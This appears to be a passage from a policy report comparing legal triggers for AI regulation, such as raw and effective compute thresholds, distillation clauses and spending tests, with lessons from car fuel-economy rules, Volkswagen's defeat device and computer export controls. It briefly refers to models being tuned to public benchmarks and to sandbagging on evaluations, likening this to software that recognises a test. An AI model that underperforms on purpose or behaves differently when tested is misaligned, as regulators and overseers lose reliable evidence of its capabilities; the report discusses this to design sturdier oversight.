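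Companies may change a car's size or weight to get an easier target. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested this in Japan, where the target fell in steps as cars got heavier. Under the standard in force until 2008, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometers per liter. At 1,520 kilograms the target dropped to 10.5, so one extra kilogram could lower it by 19%.

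The researchers used data on every new type of car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted the cars in each 10-kilogram band, fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the steps, and compared the curve with the number of cars at each step. At 1,520 kilograms there were 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kilograms there were 8.5 times as many.

Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. When the government introduced new steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights, so they are hard to explain as a coincidence of engineering.

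Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the adjustment worked against the purpose of the law. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee estimate that the added deaths cost about $1 billion a year, though they call this a rough calculation.

In their simulations, weight-based targets were still more efficient than a single target because they spread the cost of compliance more evenly, though the added weight offset part of the gain. Letting companies trade credits under a single target worked even better. A sloping target without steps, like the American one, gives companies no particular size to aim for, but they can still get an easier target by making a car slightly larger.

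An AI law that adjusted a FLOP count for another feature of a model would create a similar incentive. For example, if a law multiplied the compute of distilled models by ten, developers would try to have their models classified as something else. Relabeling a stage of training might cost a developer almost nothing, whereas a carmaker has to spend money to make a car heavier and buyers have to pay for more fuel.

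An ordinary FLOP threshold is also a step. A regulator could use Ito and Sallee's method to look for reported totals clustered just below 10^25. But their data covered at least 1,100 types of car a year, and only a few dozen AI models are near that threshold. Three or four models slightly below it would justify some questions but wouldn't show that anyone had cheated.

### Laboratory tests and driving on the road

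Companies can easily game a performance test when they know exactly what it involves. European carmakers used to measure official fuel consumption by running cars on laboratory rollers through a fixed, rather gentle pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compared the official figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers. In 2001, new cars used on average about 8% more fuel on the road than in the test. By the mid-2010s, they used about 40% more.

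When the gap grows this much, most of an official improvement can fail to appear on the road. If a car's official fuel consumption fell by 30% over the period, its consumption on the road would have fallen by only about 9%. Much of what widened the gap was legal. Carmakers could prepare unusually light test cars, choose favorable tires and temperatures, and tune engines for the speeds in the test. AI developers can similarly tune a model for a benchmark whose questions are public.

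Volkswagen illegally sold diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognized an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), found unexpectedly high emissions by driving cars with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators in September 2015.

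More careful testing in the same laboratory would probably not have exposed the software, because the cars passed the standard test. The researchers succeeded because they could get ordinary cars and measure them in conditions the manufacturer didn't control. An AI regulator can copy part of this approach by testing the version of a model that customers use, with questions the developer hasn't seen. This would make the sandbagging described earlier harder, but the regulator can't do it until the developer releases the model.

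The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, along with road tests for nitrogen oxides. Because road conditions vary and portable equipment is less precise, legislators allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in the road tests for the first several years.

The EU also required new cars to record their fuel consumption from 2021. In 2024, the European Commission published results for cars registered in 2021. Gasoline and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their official figures, even though those figures came from the newer laboratory test. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, mainly because owners charged them and drove on electricity much less than the rules assumed.

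The figure for plug-in hybrids was so far off because of an adjustment factor, the assumed share of driving on electricity. The laboratory could measure a hybrid accurately in each mode and still get the wrong overall result. An effective-compute test relies on similar assumptions, such as how many attempts a model gets at a problem and which tools it may use.

Data from real use would solve less of the problem for AI than for cars. A car uses fuel on every trip, so its records quickly show its true average fuel consumption. A regulator could compare a model's official scores with its performance for customers on coding or other everyday tasks. But few people will ever ask the model to help make a biological weapon, and a regulator wants to know, before anyone succeeds, whether it can.

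### A new formula for computer exports

In 2006, the United States changed how it measured computer performance to decide which exports needed a license. The old measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, estimated a computer's speed in millions of operations per second, and the limit had been 190,000 since 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance. The change followed a December 2005 agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Both formulas measure a computer's speed, not a total number of operations.

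The new formula adds up the peak speeds of a computer's processors after multiplying each by a weight:

Adjusted Peak Performance = sum of (W × R)

R is the number of high-precision arithmetic operations the processor can perform per second, in trillions. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which can apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. A computer with a peak speed of 10 trillion operations per second would therefore score 9 if it used vector processors and 3 if it used others.

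The president told Congress that the new formula was more accurate and easier to calculate, according to *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The formula was also meant to distinguish special-order supercomputers from computers that anyone could buy. A frontier-tracking threshold for AI has a similar aim.

An exporter can calculate a computer's Adjusted Peak Performance from its specifications before selling it. Despite its name, the metric does not measure how well the computer performs at any task. Officials could have replaced the earlier theoretical formula with a benchmark, but they chose a simpler theoretical formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* page offered a guide to the calculation, which the agency had prepared with a technical advisory committee.

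The new formula improved comparisons between different kinds of computer in a given year, but its limit still needed regular updates as computers got faster. Governments agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again in December 2015, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

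This is the closest of these cases to an adjusted FLOP count, but it gives only limited support to effective compute. It shows that a law can weight a count of operations if there are few weights, the government publishes them in advance, and each depends on something both sides can identify, such as the type of processor. The quality of a developer's training data doesn't meet that last condition, because the developer keeps the data secret and nobody can assign it a weight without running experiments.

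Weights of this kind could help with smaller problems in counting raw compute. For example, the European Commission currently counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, and a law could weight them differently. That would correct for a visible difference in hardware but leave out most of the gains from better training.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

The performance measures in these cases worked best with a stable unit of output, a standard test, and independent checks of the results. AI models only partly meet these conditions.

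The most serious gap is that effective compute lacks a stable unit. A megawatt-hour meant the same thing in 2014 as in 1998, and regulators could argue about how to treat steam or a plant's own consumption without changing the unit. The unit of effective compute can change whenever a regulator replaces the baseline or the test. Raw compute has a much more stable unit.

A standard test for AI is possible but would not last as long as one for cars. Europe used its old laboratory test for about 25 years, which gave manufacturers time to learn how to exploit it. AI models can reach top scores on a benchmark within a few years, so a regulator would have to replace its tests more often. Replacing them often would make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test, but also harder to compare new models with old ones.

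Independent checking of AI exists on a small scale. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Under Europe's old system for approving cars, carmakers could choose which national authority approved a car, and they paid the laboratories that tested it, so a strict laboratory risked losing business. An audit requirement for AI could have the same weakness if developers choose and pay their auditors.

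Access is a harder problem. The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars didn't need the company's permission, because anyone can rent a car and drive it. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but not one that a company uses only internally. They also usually can't test a released model without its safety training, which they might need to do to find out what it is capable of. A law would have to give them both kinds of access.

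These gaps make effective compute a risky choice as the sole legal trigger today, but a regulator could start collecting performance data now. American air regulators relied on fuel for decades partly because nobody had required plants to report their output. A regulator that uses a FLOP threshold could avoid the same lack of data by having every covered developer run the same few tests and report the scores along with the FLOP count. After several years, it would know how much capability a given amount of compute produces and whether any test had stayed useful long enough to serve as a legal standard.

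## Designs that combine raw compute with other measures

A regulator that collects test scores as well as FLOP counts could use both to decide which models the law covers. The possible combinations differ mainly in how they balance the risk of covering weak models against the risk of missing strong ones.

The designs are easier to compare using five hypothetical models. Suppose a legislator wants a law to cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured against a fixed baseline.

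| Model | Raw FLOP | Multiplier | Effective FLOP | Developer's yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a frontier model | 3 × 10^26 | 10 | 3 × 10^27 | $5 billion |
| B, an efficient model from a startup | 2 × 10^25 | 10 | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million |
| C, a large model trained with poor methods | 2 × 10^26 | 0.4 | 8 × 10^25 | $1.5 billion |
| D, which A's developer distilled from A | 5 × 10^24 | 60 | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion |
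| E, a small model | 4 × 10^24 | 10 | 4 × 10^25 | $50 million |

An effective-compute threshold of 10^26 would cover A, B and D. A raw threshold at the same number would cover A and C, so it would miss two models the legislator wants to cover and include one the legislator doesn't.

### Lowering the raw threshold on a schedule

The simplest combination keeps the FLOP count and lowers the threshold as training methods improve. Each year an agency would measure how much more efficient ordinary methods had become since the baseline year, publish the result as an index I, and calculate

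threshold = 10^26 / I

Developers would have to count only operations. When the index reached 10, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP and the law would cover A, B and C. It would still not cover D, whose multiplier is six times the typical one, and C would stay covered permanently.

The design depends heavily on the index. If the agency put it at 4 instead of 10, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^25 and the law would miss B. If the agency put it at 30, the law would cover all five models, including E. Errors of this size are quite possible, since the lowest and highest yearly gains in the earlier table (1.57 and 10) imply indices of about 2.5 and 100 after two years.

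No prominent proposal seems to set out this design in full. Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold to account for efficiency gains only as a last resort, because a lower threshold also covers older models. They would rather deal with the spread of capabilities through other rules. They suggest that a lowered threshold might also need a condition based on when a developer built the model.

If each year's threshold applied only to training runs that started that year, an old model would face the threshold set for the methods of its own time. A typical model trained in the baseline year with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would remain exempt, as it would under an effective-compute threshold. To help developers plan, the agency could announce each threshold a year ahead, and the law could limit any single cut to a factor of three.

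### Following the largest training run

A threshold can also rise automatically. Erben and colleagues describe one that stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 and the law would cover A and C. The regulator would not need efficiency data, and the number of covered models would stay fairly small.

They point out that the threshold ignores efficiency gains, makes planning harder, and gives leading companies a reason to disclose their training runs strategically. If A's developer announced a new run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover A or C. A company could instead hide its largest run to keep the threshold low for its rivals.

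The planning problem seems less serious. As long as the largest run keeps growing, a change in the threshold can release a developer from its duties but can't impose new ones halfway through training. At worst, the developer usually prepares for duties that no longer apply.

Tying the threshold to the industry's overall growth trend instead of a single run would make it harder to manipulate. With frontier compute growing four- to fivefold annually, a threshold of 10^26 would become 4 to 5 × 10^26 after a year. But a formula based on past growth would raise the threshold too quickly if growth slowed.

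Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer to leave adjustments to a permanent body of experts that follows the technology continuously. They also warn that post-training old base models with little compute could defeat any version of the threshold. They saw no sign of this when they wrote, though GPT-5 looks like a partial example.

### The US rule on exporting model weights

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule whose compute threshold could rise with the best open models. It restricted exports of AI chips and of model weights, the trained parameters of a model. A developer needed a license to export the weights of a closed model, one with unpublished weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. The bureau would normally refuse, except for exports to 18 partner countries such as Japan and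 Germany.

The rule exempted some models above 10^26. Its wording implies a calculation with three steps:

1. Find the most capable open model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model.
3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The estimate in step 2 is the open model's effective compute, with the best published methods as the baseline. The design is clever because somebody has to calculate effective compute for only one model, and every developer can then compare its own raw compute with the result.

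Suppose the best published methods would need 2.5 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model. The rule would then exempt C but not A. If those methods later became three times as efficient, they would need only 8.3 × 10^25 operations, but the exemption threshold would stay at 2.5 × 10^26. Under the rule, this number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give exporters certainty. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the threshold as able to "float upwards".

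The exemption existed because anyone can download an open model, so a hostile government would gain nothing by obtaining a weaker closed one. In the rule's explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would exempt closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the legal text compares training operations instead. A company with better secret methods could have used 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train a model that clearly beat the open one, and the rule would have exempted that model. The bureau knew that closed developers had such methods, because it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

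Exporters could rely on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If neither existed, they could ask the bureau to classify their model. ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find it hard to compare their own models with open ones.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date for the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it had started to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). AGORA's policy database entry, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the rule as "now defunct".

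A safety law could copy the rule that the threshold never falls, which protects developers from sudden new duties. Tying the threshold to open models makes less sense outside export control. If an open model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold would rise and exempt closed models with the same ability, so their developers could stop testing them even as the danger spread.

### A clause for distilled models

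The export rule also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. A developer who used several models with unpublished weights to generate the data still had to count the training operations of the one with the largest total.

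D's total under this clause would be at least 3.05 × 10^26 FLOP, with 5 × 10^24 from its own training and 3 × 10^26 from A's. A raw threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover D. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which leave out the teacher's training, D's total would be far lower.

The clause counts A's whole total toward any student trained mainly on A's outputs, however small the student is and however little it learned. If E's developer had also trained E mainly on A's outputs, E's total would be at least 3.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law would cover a model with less than half the effective compute the legislator had in mind.

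Developers could also avoid the clause by keeping the teacher's share of training just under 10% or by publishing the generated data. They would not have to count the training of an open-weight teacher. A company that distills another company's model may not know how much compute that model took to train, since developers often keep the figure secret. These problems matter less if the clause only determines which models to test.

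### A raw floor with a performance test above it

A legislator could extend Heim and Koessler's idea of a compute filter by using test results to determine whether the main duties apply. For example, a developer would notify the regulator and run standard tests if training a model took more than 10^25 raw FLOP. The main duties would apply only if the tests showed effective compute above 10^26 FLOP or an equivalent benchmark score.

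This design would cover A and B and release C after testing. It would miss D, which is below the floor, but adding a distillation clause would bring D in, and the law would then cover exactly the models the legislator wants. The performance test would also correct the clause's main fault, because a weak student would count as large enough to test but would then fall below the effective-compute threshold.

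A developer below the floor would know before training that it had no duties, and the regulator would not have to test hundreds of small models. One above it would know only that it had to run the tests.

The floor goes out of date, however. If the effective-compute threshold is T and the raw floor is F, a model can exceed T while staying below F when its multiplier is greater than

T / F

Here that ratio is 10. At the yearly gains of tenfold and threefold discussed earlier, ordinary developers would pass it within one to two years. The regulator would then have to lower the floor, perhaps using the same index that a falling threshold would use. Mistakes in the index would do less harm here, since a floor that is too low only means more tests. A regulator could also test a model below the floor if it seemed unusually strong for its reported compute.

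Lowering the compute floor may not be enough if models become more capable mainly through something other than larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could follow progress by tracking scarce chips and energy because that progress came mainly from scaling up pre-training.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites an extreme estimate from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who compared letting a model reason at length to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. If that gain held for every task, a model trained with 10^21 FLOP could reach the effective-compute threshold. One A100 chip at its rated speed could do that training in a little over five weeks, so no practical floor could be that low. The gain is probably far smaller on most tasks, but a floor will be least reliable where long reasoning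 helps most.

### Raw compute or a capability score, whichever comes first

A law could instead cover a model as soon as it met either of two tests, such as using 10^26 raw FLOP in training or matching the benchmark score that the baseline method would reach with that much compute. With these thresholds, it would cover A, B, C and D.

SB 1047's equivalence clause worked this way, and the EU AI Act's designation power is similar but sets no fixed score. The Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection includes *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, and the collection's editors say it considers using capability benchmarks to classify models. This work might eventually help the Commission choose a score.

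A developer has to keep both its compute count and its score low to escape the law under the either-or design, while one of the two is enough under the floor design. The either-or design is harder to game but more expensive, because every developer with a reasonably good model, including E's developer, would have to test it. A short public benchmark could rule out obviously weak models, and only the others would need a full test.

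The law also could not release C unless it let developers contest the result. The developers of B and D would learn only after training that they were covered. The raw test gives certainty only to developers above it, and the floor only to those below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would discourage companies from looking for them. This is a strong objection to using a test of weapons-related abilities as the trigger, since a company that never ran the test would have nothing to report. It applies less to a general capability score, because companies want to publish good results on coding and science.

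Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection suggests the number of users as an additional test. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, a team led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy proposed that providers report monthly user numbers to the EU's AI Office. Providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, while a model with millions could face more oversight. If E became very popular, the law could cover it despite its modest abilities.

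The reason would be different, though, because the study is concerned with effects such as bias and misinformation, which can add up when millions of people use the same model. A user threshold would do little to help find a small model that could help with a cyberattack. The regulator would also need staff who understood social effects as well as model testing.

### Covering developers instead of models

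Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger mainly on the company. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and they also consider counting only what a company spends on compute.

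In the five-model example, a $1 billion spending test would cover the developers of A and C but miss B. The duties would apply to the whole company, so they would also extend to D.

The main argument for this approach is that many risks don't come from one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run dozens of small models together as a powerful system. A law that applies only to models above a FLOP threshold could miss all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think companies change more slowly than models, so a legislature would have to update the trigger less often.

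A company-based trigger avoids some difficult questions about counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, what should happen if a covered model designs a new architecture and its developer then uses that architecture to train a strong model with little compute. A FLOP-based law would need a rule for whether the new model is also covered. Under a spending test, the developer remains covered either way.

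The definition of a new model would also matter less. The law could require the company to disclose important new abilities at regular intervals instead of reporting on each release, with an extra report before any major decision in between. Anthropic adopted a similar schedule for its own risk reports in 2026.

Spending can be difficult to measure. Accountants at a large technology company would have to separate spending on general-purpose models from spending on AI for search and advertising. Companies might also divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat closely connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

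They find it harder to answer the objection that the law would miss capable models behind the frontier. If models like B could help people make biological weapons, they write, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They suggest a separate law for smaller developers, if there are few enough of them, and more spending to protect critical infrastructure. They admit they don't have a very good answer beyond these measures.

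Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed trigger, which would cover a company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and spends a set amount each year. SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act apply their main duties in a similar way but use revenue instead of spending. A revenue test could miss a well-funded company that has not yet sold a product, since it could spend billions while earning almost nothing.

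### Matching the design to the duty

The next table shows which models each design would cover. It assumes that the largest known run used 10^27 FLOP, that all the models' weights and D's training data are unpublished, and that no open model is yet good enough to raise the export rule's threshold.

| Design | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold of 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
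| Effective threshold of 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Raw threshold lowered tenfold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A tenth of the largest run | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| US export rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raw floor of 10^25, then effective test at 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Floor and test with a distillation clause | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Raw or effective compute above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
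| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Coverage is only one of the five criteria. The ratings below are rough. "Tracks capability" means covering models above a fixed level of ability.

| Design | Tracks capability | Knowable before training | Checkable | Hard to game | Cheap to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw threshold lowered on a schedule | Medium | Yes, if announced early | High | Medium | Medium to high |
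| A tenth of the largest run | Low | Roughly | Medium | Medium | High |
| Threshold that rises with open models | Low | Roughly | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Floor and test with a distillation clause | Medium to high | Only below the floor | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Raw compute or a score | Medium to high | Only above the raw threshold | Medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Developer's spending | Low | Yes | High | Medium to high | High |

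The falling raw threshold is probably the best choice for a reporting duty, because a developer can tell in time whether it has to report, and C's developer loses little by filling in an unnecessary form. The form could also ask A's developer to list any models it has distilled from A, which would tell the regulator about D without a separate test. A threshold based on the largest run would be almost as easy to use, but it would miss B, so it suits a regulator that only wants reports on frontier models.

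An annual audit costs much more, so it matters more that the law leaves out models like C. The floor and performance test, with a distillation clause, is the best design for leaving them out. A developer won't know whether it needs an audit until it has its test results, but little is lost if the auditor starts after training. The regulator would already have the scores from the reports required of everyone above the floor.

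A spending test could then protect small companies, although a $1 billion threshold would be too high. If an audit cost $1 million, B's developer would pay 0.5% of its yearly AI spending, which seems affordable for a company whose model is above the effective-compute threshold. A developer that spends $50 million a year would pay 2%. A $100 million spending threshold would still cover B and exempt much smaller companies. The spending test could be the main trigger for audits of security and management, because those audits examine the whole company instead of its models.

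Security has to be in place during training, before test results are available, and a developer can learn in time that the duty applies only from the raw count or the spending test. A law could follow Heim and Koessler's exception for such precautions by requiring strong security above a raw-compute threshold and letting the developer relax it if the finished model scores below the effective-compute threshold.
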